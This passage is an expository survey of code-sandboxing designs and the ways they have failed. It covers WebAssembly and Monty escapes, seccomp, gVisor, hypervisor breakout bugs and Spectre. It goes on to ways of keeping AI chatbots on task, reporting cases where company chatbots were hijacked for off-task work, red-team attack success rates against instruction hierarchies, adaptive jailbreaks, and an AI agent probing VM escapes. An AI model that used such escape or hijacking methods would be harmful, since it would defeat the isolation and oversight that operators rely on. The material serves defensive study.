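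It exposed several errors in the version in use. The library stored page elements in fields with reserved names, but the checker let widgets use those names if they put them in quotation marks. A widget could therefore forge a wrapper object and make the library return a page element. ADsafe's author, who had promised a plate of shrimp if a malicious widget ever passed the checker, admitted owing one.

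Another error came from the way JavaScript converts objects to text. Some library functions, written on the assumption that a value was text, checked the value and then used it. If the value was an object, JavaScript converted it to text both times, and the object could return harmless text for the check and harmful text afterwards. The fix added a test to 18 functions.

The last of the four guarantees turned out to be false, and the author withdrew it. All widgets on a page shared JavaScript's built-in functions, so one widget could attach data to a function for another to read.

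*Typed-based verification of Web sandboxes* (Politz, Guha and Krishnamurthi, 2014) describes the final result as a proof of ADsafe's safety, but the proof is conditional. The type checker could not handle 11 lines of the library, and the 2011 work could not prove that widgets stay within their own part of the page. The researchers tested, but did not prove, that every widget the real checker accepts fits the Widget type. They also assumed that the page had not added anything to JavaScript's built-in objects, although pages often do.

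### Object-capability languages

In an object-capability language, code can use only the objects to which it holds a reference. E, which Mark Miller and others designed in the late 1990s, gives code few ways to get a reference: it can create an object, receive a reference when it is set up, or receive one in a call from code that already has it. Confined code has no global function for opening files. A sales script given a reference to the file of the month's orders cannot use it to reach the rest of the disk, whereas in Python a script could get the file object's type and use that to open other files.

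Hardened JavaScript applies this discipline to an existing language. Before running untrusted code, the application freezes JavaScript's built-in objects so that nobody can alter them. It then runs each program in a compartment that contains only the global names the application has put there. Freezing closes the channel that defeated ADsafe's fourth guarantee, but it breaks older libraries that modify built-in objects when they load. A compartment does not limit time or memory, so a hostile program can still hang the application.

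Cappos and colleagues point out that two earlier object-capability subsets, Joe-E for Java and Emily for OCaml, left privileged standard libraries out of their protection. Their language, Repy, is a subset of Python that addresses this gap. Its kernel offers scripts just 32 functions, including 13 for networking and six for files in a single directory. They rebuilt everything else above the kernel, even module loading, in layers that each receive functions only from the layer below, so an attacker who finds a bug in the XML parser, for example, gains only the access that code already had.

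Cappos and colleagues estimated the benefit by working out what published Java vulnerabilities would have done in Repy. Of the bugs that had let attackers run arbitrary code in Java, eight were comparable, and Repy would probably have contained at least six of them. The researchers were judging their own design, although three of them rated each bug separately before comparing notes. Repy had also run for 20 months on thousands of volunteers' machines as part of a network research project.

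Repy still depended on CPython, so its designers admitted only features that were simple, stable and widely used. They excluded new-style classes, which can extend Python's basic types, and other mechanisms that were complex or new to the language. This was sensible, since new-style classes had led to the end of rexec. Crossing from one layer to another took 6 to 15 microseconds, much longer than an ordinary function call but about a thousandth as long as a comparable call between processes.

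### Starlark and eBPF

A script with no access to the outside can still run forever. Starlark, a Python-like language that Google created for its build tool Bazel, gives up some generality to prevent this. It has no "while" loops and forbids functions from calling themselves. A "for" loop goes through a collection that cannot grow during the loop, so every program eventually stops. Starlark also has no built-in access to files, networks or the clock, though the host application can add functions that provide it.

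Starlark could easily total the month's orders, but it is poorly suited to a calculation that must repeat an unknown number of times before it reaches an answer. The host also still needs a time limit, because even a program that is certain to stop can run for years if it has a few nested loops.

eBPF lets people load small programs into the Linux kernel, for example to filter network traffic. A faulty program there could crash the machine or give an attacker control of it, so a component called the verifier examines each program first. It follows the possible paths through the program and tracks what each register (a slot for one value) might contain, including the range of any number. Suppose a program uses a number from a network packet to pick an entry from a table of 16. The program has to check that the number is below 16. On the path where the check succeeds, the verifier narrows the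 range to 0 to 15 and allows the read. It rejects any program that might read outside permitted memory or that it cannot show will finish. Programs can call only the kernel functions approved for their purpose.

The eBPF verifier often rejects correct programs because it cannot prove that they are safe, and programmers then have to rewrite them. Accepting an unsafe program is much worse. In 2020 the security researcher Manfred Paul found that the verifier miscalculated the possible range of some numbers after 32-bit operations, so a program could pass the check and then read and write kernel memory outside its limits. The verifier is well over 10,000 lines long, all of it in the trusted computing base. Many Linux distributions now let only administrators load eBPF programs by default.

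### A WebAssembly module with two imports

WebAssembly, the low-level format that Pyodide runs on, restricts what a program can access without restricting what it can compute. Compilers can translate C, Rust and many other languages into it. W3C's *WebAssembly JavaScript Interface* explains that the core specification deliberately leaves out how programs interact with their surroundings. A module, the unit of WebAssembly code, can call its own functions and those it imports, and the host application controls what the imported functions do.

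An example module in WebAssembly's JavaScript interface documentation imports two functions, import1 and import2, which take no input and return no result. The host connects import1 to a function that prints "hello," and import2 to one that prints "world!". The module calls import1 when it starts and provides the host with a function that calls import2.

Inside the module, the imported functions are numbered 0 and 1, and the module's own two functions are numbered 2 and 3. The following table shows what the module could do if someone rewrote it but kept the same imports.

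| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Call import1 or import2 | The host prints its fixed text |
| Call function number 4 | The runtime rejects the module before it starts, because there is no such function |
| Open a file | WebAssembly has no instruction for this, and neither import does it |
| Print different text | Neither import accepts any text |
| Inspect import1 to find the browser's console behind it | WebAssembly has no instruction for looking inside an imported function |
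| Read the host's memory | The runtime confines every read to the module's own memory |
| Loop forever | This works unless the host sets a limit |

The module can also call its two imports in any order, so the sequence of greetings could carry a message to somebody watching the output. This is the kind of leak Lampson described, but this module receives no data and so has nothing worth leaking.

A useful program usually needs access to things outside itself, such as files and network connections. WASI is a standard set of imports for these. According to WASI's *Security*, a module starts with no access to the outside world and gets only what the host explicitly grants.

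### How WebAssembly sandboxes have failed

These guarantees assume that the runtime implements WebAssembly correctly. The developers of Wasmtime, a widely used runtime, wrote it in Rust, which prevents most memory errors. They also tested much of it continuously with random inputs and formally verified rules that one of its compilers uses to produce machine code. *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (Bytecode Alliance, 2026) nevertheless announced 12 vulnerabilities at once, three times as many as in all of 2025. Two were critical and allowed a module to escape its sandbox. The developers had found 11 of the 12 themselves in three weeks, using tools based on language models.

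One of the critical flaws was in the verified rules. The developers had changed them in version 32 without updating the formal model, so the proof described older code. Updating the model later revealed the same bug. Neither critical flaw affected the compiler and processor type that production systems have mostly used and that had received the most scrutiny. The functions that a host provides can also contain bugs. RustSec's *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain trailing slashes* (2026) records a Wasmtime flaw, rated 8.8 out of 10, in the handling of file paths.

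A correct runtime does not help if the host gives code too much access. WebAssembly's *Security* leaves policy to the application that embeds the module. mcp-run-python, a tool for running Python written by AI models, had two vulnerabilities that did not require a flaw in WebAssembly. The tool used Pyodide without restricting Pyodide's bridge to JavaScript. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25905* (2026) reports that Python code could cross this bridge and alter the host's JavaScript environment, much as in the seven products that Cyera examined. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25904* (2026) reports that the tool's outer sandbox also allowed connections to the host machine, so a script could send requests to internal services.

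### Monty, a Python written afresh for AI

Pydantic, the company behind mcp-run-python, has also written a new Python runtime, as Carlson expected somebody would have to. In February 2026 it released Monty, a Rust interpreter for short programs that AI models produce. Pydantic's *Security Model* explains that if the host supplies no functions or folders, a script cannot read a file, open a network connection or start another program, because the interpreter contains no code to do these things. By default the script can still read the clock.

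Pydantic's *Monty* gives the example of a model working out how long a chocolate bar could power a 10-watt bulb. The host provides one function, which looks up a food's nutritional values. When the model's script calls it, Monty pauses and the host does the lookup. The script receives only the result, 230 kilocalories, and calculates that the bulb would stay lit for 26.7 hours.

In spring 2026, Pydantic put Monty on a public server and offered $5,000 to anyone who could use a flaw in it to read either of two secrets. One was in a file and the other was in an environment variable, a setting that the operating system passes to a program. The server received almost 1.5 million requests from about 650 addresses. Owen Kwan of Veria Labs escaped and read the variable in less than 48 hours.

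Pydantic's postmortem traces the escape to a combination of two bugs. Rust lets programmers mark code as unsafe, which makes them, rather than the compiler, responsible for its use of memory. Monty's developers did this in a few places and documented the conditions that each passage relied on. They assumed that an object would stay in place while the interpreter was using it. However, Monty's garbage collector, which frees memory a script no longer needs, worked from an incomplete record of the objects in use. It could free a list that Monty was still sorting, and an attacker's data could take its place. Without the unsafe passage, the collector's mistake would almost certainly have caused nothing worse than crashes and wrong results.

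Pydantic fixed the collector and, unlike Stinner with pysandbox, did not have to remove anything from the language. The security hole in Monty came from behavior that Python isn't supposed to have, so closing it took nothing away from legitimate scripts. This is probably the greatest practical advantage of starting from scratch.

A single escape in over a million attacks was enough to lose the secret, though the postmortem presents that record as a credit to the design. Pydantic conceded before the second round that the requests had not covered every possible line of attack. According to the postmortem, the collector's design did not rule out another omission of the same kind.

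The challenge had a less serious flaw in its host code. Visitors could read files that others had written to a simulated file system, so somebody planted a fake secret and several people reported it as the real one. The developer who wrote Monty's file interface had misused it when setting up the server. According to Pydantic's security documentation, Monty limits a script to what the host hands over, but "cannot guarantee that what you handed it is safe". For example, a host function that fetches any web address gives the script access to the whole network.

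Nobody escaped Monty in the second round, which began at the end of May. Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results* announced a third round for August, with a prize of up to 20,000 dollars. By then Monty ran in a separate process, so a crash in Monty no longer crashed the application.

### The price of a smaller language

Hopper's *Pydantic Monty* (2026) reported that Monty lacked classes, generators and most of Python's standard modules at its release. It has since gained many features, including several common standard modules, but Pydantic's *Agent Sandboxes* says that users still cannot install third-party packages. Much of Python's usefulness comes from those packages, and many contain compiled C code, which Monty cannot call. Each feature Pydantic adds also enlarges the interpreter that users have to trust.

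For short programs that mostly call tools, the smaller language seems to be enough. In 5,276 runs, Pydantic compared models that called tools one at a time with models that wrote programs for Monty. On long tasks, Claude Haiku 5.5 succeeded 64% of the time with separate calls and 94% with programs, and six of the other seven models also improved. The comparison does not show how much better the models would have done with full Python.

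Monty also starts quickly. Pydantic measured 1.2 milliseconds to get a sandbox and run ten commands, compared with 900 milliseconds for a container on the same machine. The gap partly reflects the setup, because Monty's sandbox came from a pool that was already running, while the container started from nothing and had to repeat earlier commands. Pydantic recommends a container or a virtual machine for agents that install packages, run build tools or work through a real file system.

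## Putting the boundary outside the interpreter

Coghlan recalled in the pysandbox thread that the standard advice from Python's core developers on sandboxing Python code was to run it in a separate process and let the operating system confine that process. Inside the process, the script may use every feature of the language, including introspection. But to read a file, open a network connection or start another program, it has to send a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A component that controls these requests can limit what the script affects without restricting what it computes or examining how it came to make the requests.

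### One file request in PyPy's sandbox

PyPy's sandbox uses two processes. One runs a special version of the interpreter in which, according to PyPy's *rsandbox.py*, a stub replaces every call to the outside. A stub is a short piece of code that sends a message and waits for an answer. The other process, the controller, reads the messages and answers them. One user hoped to load the sandbox into ordinary Python as a module, but learned in a 2007 mailing-list thread, *Sandboxing in Pypy and Crunchy*, that this was impossible because PyPy's developers add the stubs when they translate the interpreter into C.

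Suppose a script that totals the month's orders asks to open the file /tmp/orders.csv. The controller's source code, published by PyPy, handles the request as follows:

1. The stub sends the name of the operation, the path, and whether the script wants to read or write. The script then waits.
2. The controller looks for a handler, a function that somebody has written for this operation. If there is none, the request fails.
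3. The handler looks up the path in a virtual directory tree that exists only in the controller. The script's /tmp may correspond to one folder elsewhere on the real disk. The machine's password file is not in the tree unless a developer put it there.
4. If the script asked to write, the handler refuses.
5. Otherwise the handler opens the file, picks an unused number from 3 to 49, notes which file it stands for, and returns the number.
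6. To read the file, the script sends the number back, and the controller returns up to 256 kilobytes at a time.

The number does not refer to anything in the operating system. If the script makes up a different number, the controller finds no file for it and returns an error. Introspection doesn't help the script either. If it tried the Python Wiki's trick with an open file's type, it would only send the controller another request, and the controller would look up the new path in the same tree.

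This holds only if the controller is correct and the interpreter has no other way out. The controller is a few hundred lines of Python that handle about two dozen operations. It avoids Python's built-in decoder for the messages, because a malicious message might crash it. According to PyPy's documentation, an attacker could in theory exploit a crash to take over the interpreter's process. But a program generates PyPy's C code and adds checks against reading or writing outside permitted memory, so a reviewer can concentrate on the generator. In CPython, Stinner had to worry about more than 126,000 handwritten lines.

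PyPy's developers no longer maintain this version. In *Sandbox 2*, Rigo (2019) announced a successor whose messages resemble real system calls. The successor can forward all of these calls to the controller, which decides which ones to support. Rigo acknowledged that this puts more responsibility on the controller.

### Deciding what to let through

Stinner had already heard in 2014 that PyPy's sandbox didn't work until users wrote a policy for system calls. He suspected that this only moved the complexity into the policy. Coghlan (2014) replied in *Reviving restricted mode?* that the hard part is allowing some activities and no others. PyPy's sandbox and a similar tool in Fedora Linux both do the easy part, denying everything by default, and leave users to specify what to allow.

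The controller's file handlers, for example, are careful, but its source code also includes an optional version with network access, which connects to any machine the script specifies. A developer who wanted a script to fetch exchange rates from one website would have to write a rule limiting it to that site. Even then, a script that could also read the order file might send the orders to the website, although neither permission looks dangerous on its own.

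With the boundary outside the interpreter, whoever writes the policy doesn't need to know the interpreter's internals, but still has to know what each permitted request makes possible. Pysandbox was defeated because the compiler could read files. In PyPy's sandbox, the compiler would have to send the controller the same request as any other code, and the controller would treat it the same way. As Coghlan described the removal of rexec and Bastion, sandboxing was hard enough for operating systems, and Python's developers decided not to attempt the harder version inside a process.

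### Filtering system calls

Linux has a built-in feature, seccomp, for blocking system calls. A process gives the kernel a short filter program, and the kernel runs it before each later system call. The filter receives information about the call, including its identifying number and the values passed with it, and returns a result, such as allowing the call, returning an error or killing the process. Programs that the process starts get the same filter. If several filters apply, the kernel applies the strictest result, so a confined program can't loosen its limits by adding another filter.

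Seccomp could stop the sales script from opening files, but it could not allow only the order file. A program passes a file's name to the kernel as a pointer, which is an address in memory, and a seccomp filter cannot read what is stored there. Filters are restricted this way because another part of the program could change the name after the filter checked it and before the kernel used it. ADsafe's library had a similar gap between check and use.

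*Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, therefore states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox". It describes filtering as a tool that sandbox developers can use to reduce how much of the kernel a program can reach. PyPy's controller, for instance, can switch on an early form of seccomp as a second barrier.

A filter is short enough to review line by line, but its author can still make a wrong assumption. On some processors, programs can make system calls under more than one convention, and the same number may refer to different calls depending on the convention. A filter that checks only the number may permit the wrong call. A larger problem is that every permitted call still goes to the full host kernel. The developers of gVisor, a sandbox that Google released as open source, describe a program confined only in this way as "one system call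 away from host compromise".

### A second kernel

gVisor places a kernel of its own between the program and the real one. This component, the Sentry, is written in the language Go and runs as an ordinary program. It intercepts every system call from the confined program and does the work itself, with its own versions of Linux's file, memory and network functions. If the program asks for its process number, for example, the Sentry finds the answer in its own table and never contacts the real kernel. Some requests do lead the Sentry to make a system call, but it never passes on the program's own.

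The Sentry runs under a seccomp filter. In stricter configurations it cannot open files or create network connections, and a helper process called the Gofer supplies the files it needs. An attacker who takes over the Sentry still has to find a flaw in one of the few system calls the filter allows.

According to gVisor's *Security Model*, its developers list those calls explicitly, so a reviewer can check them. gVisor is also written in Go, which prevents most memory errors, and the developers keep code that bypasses Go's protections in files whose names end in "unsafe.go". The drawback is that programs can't use any Linux feature the developers haven't rebuilt.

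### Virtual machines

A virtual machine, or guest, is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A script inside it sends its system calls to the guest's kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel controls only the simulated computer. On the real machine, or host, a program called a hypervisor keeps the guests apart with the processor's help. The processor translates every memory address a guest uses through a table that the hypervisor maintains, so the guest can't access memory that isn't in the table. Certain events, such as some requests to a simulated device, stop the guest and hand control to the hypervisor.

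gVisor's developers call virtual machines the gold standard for isolation, at a steep cost in memory and startup time. The processor, the hypervisor and the host code that imitates disks and network cards all have to be correct. The amount of such code varies, and some of it is more complicated than a simple system call, so gVisor's developers caution against assuming that a virtual machine is safer merely because it uses special hardware. Firecracker, which Amazon wrote for running many small virtual machines, imitates only a handful of devices. It relies on KVM, the hypervisor built into the Linux kernel.

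### The browser's broker

Chrome runs web pages in processes called renderers. Windows checks a process's security token when the process requests access to something, and Chrome removes almost every right from each renderer's token. The main browser process acts as a broker, opening most of what a renderer needs and passing it a handle to each open resource. A handle is a reference that works much like a capability.

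If a confined process needs more access, a developer can add a rule. *Sandbox*, a document from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, gives an example of a rule that lets a process read, but not change, files in a log folder if their names fit a pattern. The broker checks the process's request against the rule, then carries out, alters or refuses the request. The confined process also checks the rules, but only to save time. Chromium's developers assume that an attacker controls the process almost from the start, so the broker doesn't rely on that check.

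With this arrangement, protecting the user's files depends on the broker and Windows being correct, and no longer on the JavaScript engine. In February 2026, Google patched a Chrome flaw that probably let a malicious page run its own code. SecurityWeek reported that an attacker would likely need another flaw to take over the computer, since the code would run inside the sandbox. The code could still have stolen data from the browser.

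### Kernel and hypervisor bugs

Each of these designs still relies on some trusted code, and an attacker who finds a bug in that code may get out. Between June and November 2026, researchers published at least five bugs in Linux that let a guest attack its host. Antipov (2026) reported ITScape in *Арендовал виртуалку* and covered Januscape in *16 лет в коде*. Fikar described another, which dated from 2020, in *Zapscape*.

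| Flaw | Published in 2026 | Location | Time unnoticed | What a guest could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITScape | June | KVM on Arm processors | 2 years | Gain the powers of the host's kernel |
| Januscape | July | KVM | 16 years | At least crash the host |
| Zapscape | August | KVM's memory management | About 6 years | Take over the host |
| PwnEscape | October | The host's network code | Not reported | Read host memory and, in a lab test, take over the host |
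| CVE-2026-99312 | November | KVM's support for nested virtual machines on AMD processors | Almost 4 years | Read host memory and, in a lab test, change it |

PwnEscape came out of a public contest. Vercel, a web hosting company, runs its customers' code and AI agents in Firecracker virtual machines. On 18 August it set aside up to a million dollars for anyone who could break in. Antipov's *Из гостевой VM прямо в root* (2026) reports that Paulos Yibelo received 50,000 dollars, the most Vercel would pay for one report. Yibelo had read host memory from Vercel's live sandboxes. According to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), researchers ran code on the host only in the lab.

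The flaw was in the host's network code, not in KVM. A guest sends a packet along with information about its checksum, a number used to detect damaged data. Blanco (2026) explains in *PwnEscape* that the host's network code acted on this information after it had finished validating the packet. Ordinary network code had become part of the boundary because it handled data from guests. The kernel developer Michael Tsirkin wrote that a packet with bad checksum information could "cause a bunch of mischief" (quoted in Wallen, *PwnEscape Poses VM Vulnerability*). Researchers later used the flaw for a full breakout from Firecracker (iTnews, *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*).

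In the November case, Oren Yomtov of the security firm Terra Security rented a virtual machine from the cloud company DigitalOcean and read about 127 gigabytes of the host's memory. On a shared server, that memory can include other customers' data. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) traces the flaw to a virtual machine running inside another one. When a certain reset stopped the inner machine, the processor kept using a translation table in memory that the kernel had freed for other purposes. A guest could fill that memory with its own entries to reach any part of the host.

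Kernel developers had introduced this error in 2022 while fixing a different security hole. They assumed the fix restored everything belonging to the outer machine, but it missed one pointer. Many cloud providers were protected from the bug before anyone knew about it because they hadn't enabled nested virtual machines on AMD processors, a feature their customers didn't need.

### Leaks through timing

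A component that checks requests can't stop a leak that involves no request. Lampson's covert channels were leaks of this kind, but they needed a program designed to send a signal. A side channel reveals a program's data as an unintended effect of running it. Spectre, a family of attacks that researchers disclosed in January 2018, uses a side channel in the processor.

To save time, processors predict what a program will do next and start on it early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small, fast memory. A program can time its own memory reads to find out what is in the cache, and infer data it isn't allowed to read. JavaScript on a web page could use this method to read other sites' data held in the same renderer, even if the browser had no bugs.

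*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) compares three remedies that browser makers tried. Most began by making clocks less precise. They rounded the time to 20 microseconds or even a millisecond, and disabled a shared-memory feature that pages could use to build a better clock. This was a blocklist of clocks, and it had the usual weakness that nobody could be sure it was complete, because a web page has many ways to measure time. Attackers could also magnify the timing differences until a coarse clock could detect them. Legitimate applications such as AutoCAD, which depended on the shared-memory feature, lost it.

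Browser makers also changed their JavaScript compilers to prevent dangerous guesses. The changes slowed some programs by up to 15%, and new variants of the attack kept appearing. Chrome's JavaScript team concluded that the approach was impractical.

Chrome's lasting answer was Site Isolation, which gives each website its own renderer process. The design assumes that a page can read everything in its process, so it tries to keep other sites' data out. Google had worked on it for years to contain ordinary browser bugs, and by July 2018 was moving 99% of Chrome users to it, as The Register's *Google's ghost busters* (2018) reported. This let Google plan to restore precise clocks on desktop computers (Google, 2018).

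*Site Isolation* (Oskov, 2019) reports that the change took five years and about 4,000 code changes. It increased Chrome's memory use by 9 to 13% and delayed the first appearance of a page's content by at most 2.25%. In the six months before the change, Chrome's developers received nine reports of bugs that let one site read another's content. In the six months after, they received two, and Site Isolation blocked both.

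Some timing leaks remain even when sites run in separate processes. Reis and colleagues count five such bugs, in which one site learned something about another from the timing of events, such as when a page finished loading. They rely on the makers of operating systems and processors to prevent attacks on other processes' memory. gVisor's developers do the same, because a program in their sandbox uses the processor directly.

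### Mistakes in the service that grants exceptions

A broker can be tricked into granting too much access. In March 2025, researchers at Kaspersky found that attackers were exploiting a flaw of this kind in Chrome against media outlets, universities and government bodies in Russia. MITRE's *CVE-2025-2783* (2025) attributes the flaw to an incorrect handle in Mojo, the system Chrome's processes use to exchange messages.

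Infosecurity Magazine's *Chrome Zero-Day Actively Exploited in Attacks by Mem3nt0 mori* traces the error to pseudo handles, Windows placeholders whose meaning depends on which process uses them. A value that is harmless in one process can therefore refer to something powerful in another. The attackers could run code in the browser process, which made the broker a confused deputy. Firefox's developers later found a related mistake in their own browser.

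Other Mojo flaws followed in 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-8580* (2026) records a memory error from May that could have allowed a sandbox escape. Averlon's *CVE-2026-14109* describes another flaw as insufficient policy enforcement and scores it 9.6 out of 10, while Chromium rated it low. The ratings may differ because they give different weight to the requirement that an attacker must already have taken over a renderer.

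### How well outside boundaries have worked

Escaping a boundary outside the interpreter has generally taken attackers more work than escaping the Python sandboxes did. pysandbox and Ribbens's sandbox each lasted less than a day in public challenges. Vercel's contest offered much larger prizes, but it had been running for about six weeks when the news of Yibelo's escape came out. The 2025 attack on Chrome needed at least two exploits, one to take over a renderer and another to get out of it. In a September 2026 experiment that Antipov describes, an AI agent found ways out of virtual machines using KVM and QEMU, an older program for imitating devices, but could not complete an escape from Firecracker. PwnEscape became public a few weeks later.

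It is harder to say how rare escapes have become. The KVM flaws went unnoticed for two to 16 years, so the earlier lack of reports was weak evidence of safety, as it had been for vm2. Chrome's fall from nine reports to two is better evidence, because researchers were looking for such bugs in both periods, but the numbers are small and cover only one kind of attack.

Repairs to a boundary outside the interpreter have been less damaging than Stinner's repairs were to pysandbox. DigitalOcean patched the kernel on its running servers, and its customers didn't have to do anything or give up any feature of their programs. New Python features don't normally give a script new ways to interact with the kernel, so the boundary's maintainers can mostly ignore changes to the language, though they still have to keep up with changes to the kernel.

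None of this makes escape impossible. gVisor (2019) acknowledges that attackers with enough time and resources may succeed, and describes the aim as making every layer as hard as possible for them to breach. That standard is workable for a hosting company that can repair its servers within days, but it is less reassuring where a single escape would do lasting harm.

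## Telling or training a model to stay on one task

A virtual machine can keep a shop's AI assistant away from the rest of the shop's computers, but it won't stop the assistant from doing a customer's programming homework, because the assistant has to send text to customers and a program is text. Whether the assistant sticks to orders depends mostly on what its developers have told or trained the model to do.

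### Company chatbots that did other work

*AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) describes an early failure at the delivery company DPD. According to TIME, a frustrated customer got the company's chatbot to swear, tell a joke and call DPD the "worst delivery firm in the world".

In March 2026, developers found that Pepper, the ordering bot of the restaurant chain Chipotle, would also write Python. One of them, Maksim Soltan, worked out how the chat page communicated with Chipotle's servers. Another, Rob Dezendorf, used this to connect Pepper to a popular coding tool so programmers could use it for free. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that Chipotle quickly changed its product to prevent this. Users had also got free programming help from Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, and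 according to CX Foundation (2026), Amazon had not restricted it further by late March.

The direct damage was small. A lawyer interviewed by Gizmodo compared the use of Pepper to taking too many free samples in a supermarket. But the cases involved no break-in and hardly any skill. We also can't tell from them how often a bot goes off task when a developer has tried to prevent it, because measuring that takes a controlled test.

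### What a system prompt changes

Developers usually give a model a job with a system prompt, a text they place before the conversation. It might tell the model to answer questions about orders and decline everything else. Anthropic's *Before building with Claude* advises developers to sketch an ideal conversation first, and its example for a car insurer includes a customer who asks about something unrelated to insurance or cars.

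A system prompt changes the model's input but not its weights, the numbers set during training. This makes a prompt easy to write and correct, but it takes priority over the customer's message only if the model has been trained to give it priority.

### The instruction hierarchy

In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, an order of priority among the sources of text in a conversation. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes the original order as system message first, then the user's message, then the output of tools such as a search engine. OpenAI has since added a level, between the system message and the user's message, for the developer who builds a product on the model.

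Guo and colleagues define the rule formally. Let $R_0$ be all possible replies, and let $S_i$ be the replies that satisfy the instructions at level $i$, counting from the top. The set of acceptable replies then shrinks level by level:

$$R_i = R_{i-1} \cap S_i \ \text{ if any reply belongs to both sets, and otherwise } \ R_i = R_{i-1}$$

Suppose the shop's prompt tells the model to answer only questions about orders, and a customer asks for a sorting program. No reply satisfies both, so the model should ignore the customer's request. But if the prompt merely tells the model to help customers with their orders, a reply containing the program may not conflict with the prompt, in which case the rule allows it.

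The hierarchy therefore permits anything that no higher level forbids, so it is a blocklist in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense. This is partly deliberate, since OpenAI (2025) wants its models to obey users and developers except in specific categories of request. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a small set of rules that nobody can override and a larger set of defaults that people can change. A developer who wants an allowlist has to write one into the prompt by stating that everything not mentioned is off limits.

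Later designs have more levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five, including one for users' personal settings, so there are ten pairs of levels in which the model has to put one above the other. In an operating system the processor enforces such levels, but a language model is only trained to respect them. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) explains that a model can internally give the user's request more weight than the system prompt, and therefore follow the request.

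### Training the hierarchy, and testing it

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, to respect the hierarchy more reliably. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model's answers are scored and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The tasks were deliberately simple. For example, a system message might forbid a certain word, and a few lines of Python would check whether the reply contained it. Another model wrote user messages meant to provoke violations and revised them as GPT-5-Mini improved.

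Across 16 tests, the average share of replies that followed the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The training data also had to include harmless requests that looked forbidden. Without them, the model's score for avoiding needless refusals dropped from 95% to 83%. The trained model also did slightly worse on measures of how much users like its answers.

Guo and colleagues then paid 127 people to attack the models, with a bounty for each success and unlimited attempts. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. When a second copy of the model checked each reply, they succeeded on 7.1%. Only about four in a thousand individual attempts against the trained model worked, but the attackers averaged 52 attempts per task.

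The improved GPT-5-Mini scored 100% on a fixed collection of prompt injections, up from 44%. But when the researchers also trained an attacking model against it, the attacker's success rate kept climbing as training continued. Although the tests differ, the contrast is a reason to distrust perfect scores on attacks prepared in advance. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past published defenses against both jailbreaks and prompt injections by adapting their attacks to each defense.

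### The aim of scoping, stated formally

The hierarchy is a general rule for all products, but a developer with one product can instead train a model to do only that product's job. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term "scoping" for this and compared the main ways of doing it.

They write the model as a function $f_\theta$ that turns a request $x$ into an answer, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. A second function $g$ equals 1 if the answer is a rejection and 0 if it is not. Given some requests to accept, $x_a$, and some to reject, $x_r$, the aim is to find a change $\Delta$ to the weights that does two things:

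$$\text{minimize } \mathbb{E}_{x_a}\left[g(f_{\theta+\Delta}(x_a))\right] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{maximize } \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\left[g(f_{\theta+\Delta}(x_r))\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over requests. The model should also do its permitted task as well as before, so a third function scores the quality of the accepted answers.

Rejecting "all other requests" is difficult because a developer can collect examples of only some kinds. Yunis and colleagues therefore tested each method on kinds of request that appeared in neither training set.

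### Five ways of scoping

The simplest method was a system prompt that listed the permitted tasks and instructed the model to answer anything else with "I cannot answer that." The other methods kept this prompt and added training. All but one used LoRA, which adds small adjustable matrices to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce given answers. Here those were the correct answers from the data set for permitted requests and the standard refusal for all others. Preference training shows the model two answers to each request and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The better answer was the correct one for permitted requests and the refusal for off-task requests. The researchers used a variant called direct preference optimization, which also penalizes the model for drifting too far from its original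 behavior.

Both methods teach the model what to say. Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues invented in 2024 to stop dangerous answers, work on the model's internal state instead. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a vector for every token, called a representation. Circuit-breaker training compares the representations before and after the change to the weights, and minimizes two quantities:

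$$\mathcal{L}_a = \left\lVert \mathrm{rep}(f_\theta(x_a)) - \mathrm{rep}(f_{\theta+\Delta}(x_a)) \right\rVert_2^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \max\{0,\ \cos(\mathrm{rep}(f_\theta(x_r)),\ \mathrm{rep}(f_{\theta+\Delta}(x_r)))\}$$

The first loss is the squared distance between the old and new representations of a permitted request, so minimizing it keeps the model handling that request the same way. The second loss uses the cosine of the angle between the old and new representations of an off-task request. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way, and minimizing it turns the new representation away from the old one until they are at right angles and the cosine is 0. Training minimizes the sum $m_a \mathcal{L}_a + m_r \mathcal{L}_r$, where the multipliers $m_a$ and $m_r$ change during training.

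A model that has lost its usual representation of a request can't answer it sensibly. It often repeats the same token, which the researchers counted as a rejection. A shop using such a model would have to detect this output and replace it with a polite refusal.

A probe is a small separate network that classifies a request as one to accept or reject, without changing the model. Its input is the model's representations of the request, averaged over the tokens in each layer. The surrounding software then has to act on the result, as it would with a separate classifier, but a probe reuses what the model has already computed.

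All five methods restrict what a model does but leave the underlying ability in place, whereas unlearning tries to remove it. The scoped model has been trained to refuse a request for a sorting program, or something intercepts the request, but most of the model's knowledge of sorting remains.

### What the scoping study measured

Most of the data came from *Super-NaturalInstructions*, a public collection of language tasks. Yunis and colleagues used eight kinds of task:

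- judging the sentiment of a text
- detecting toxic language
- summarizing
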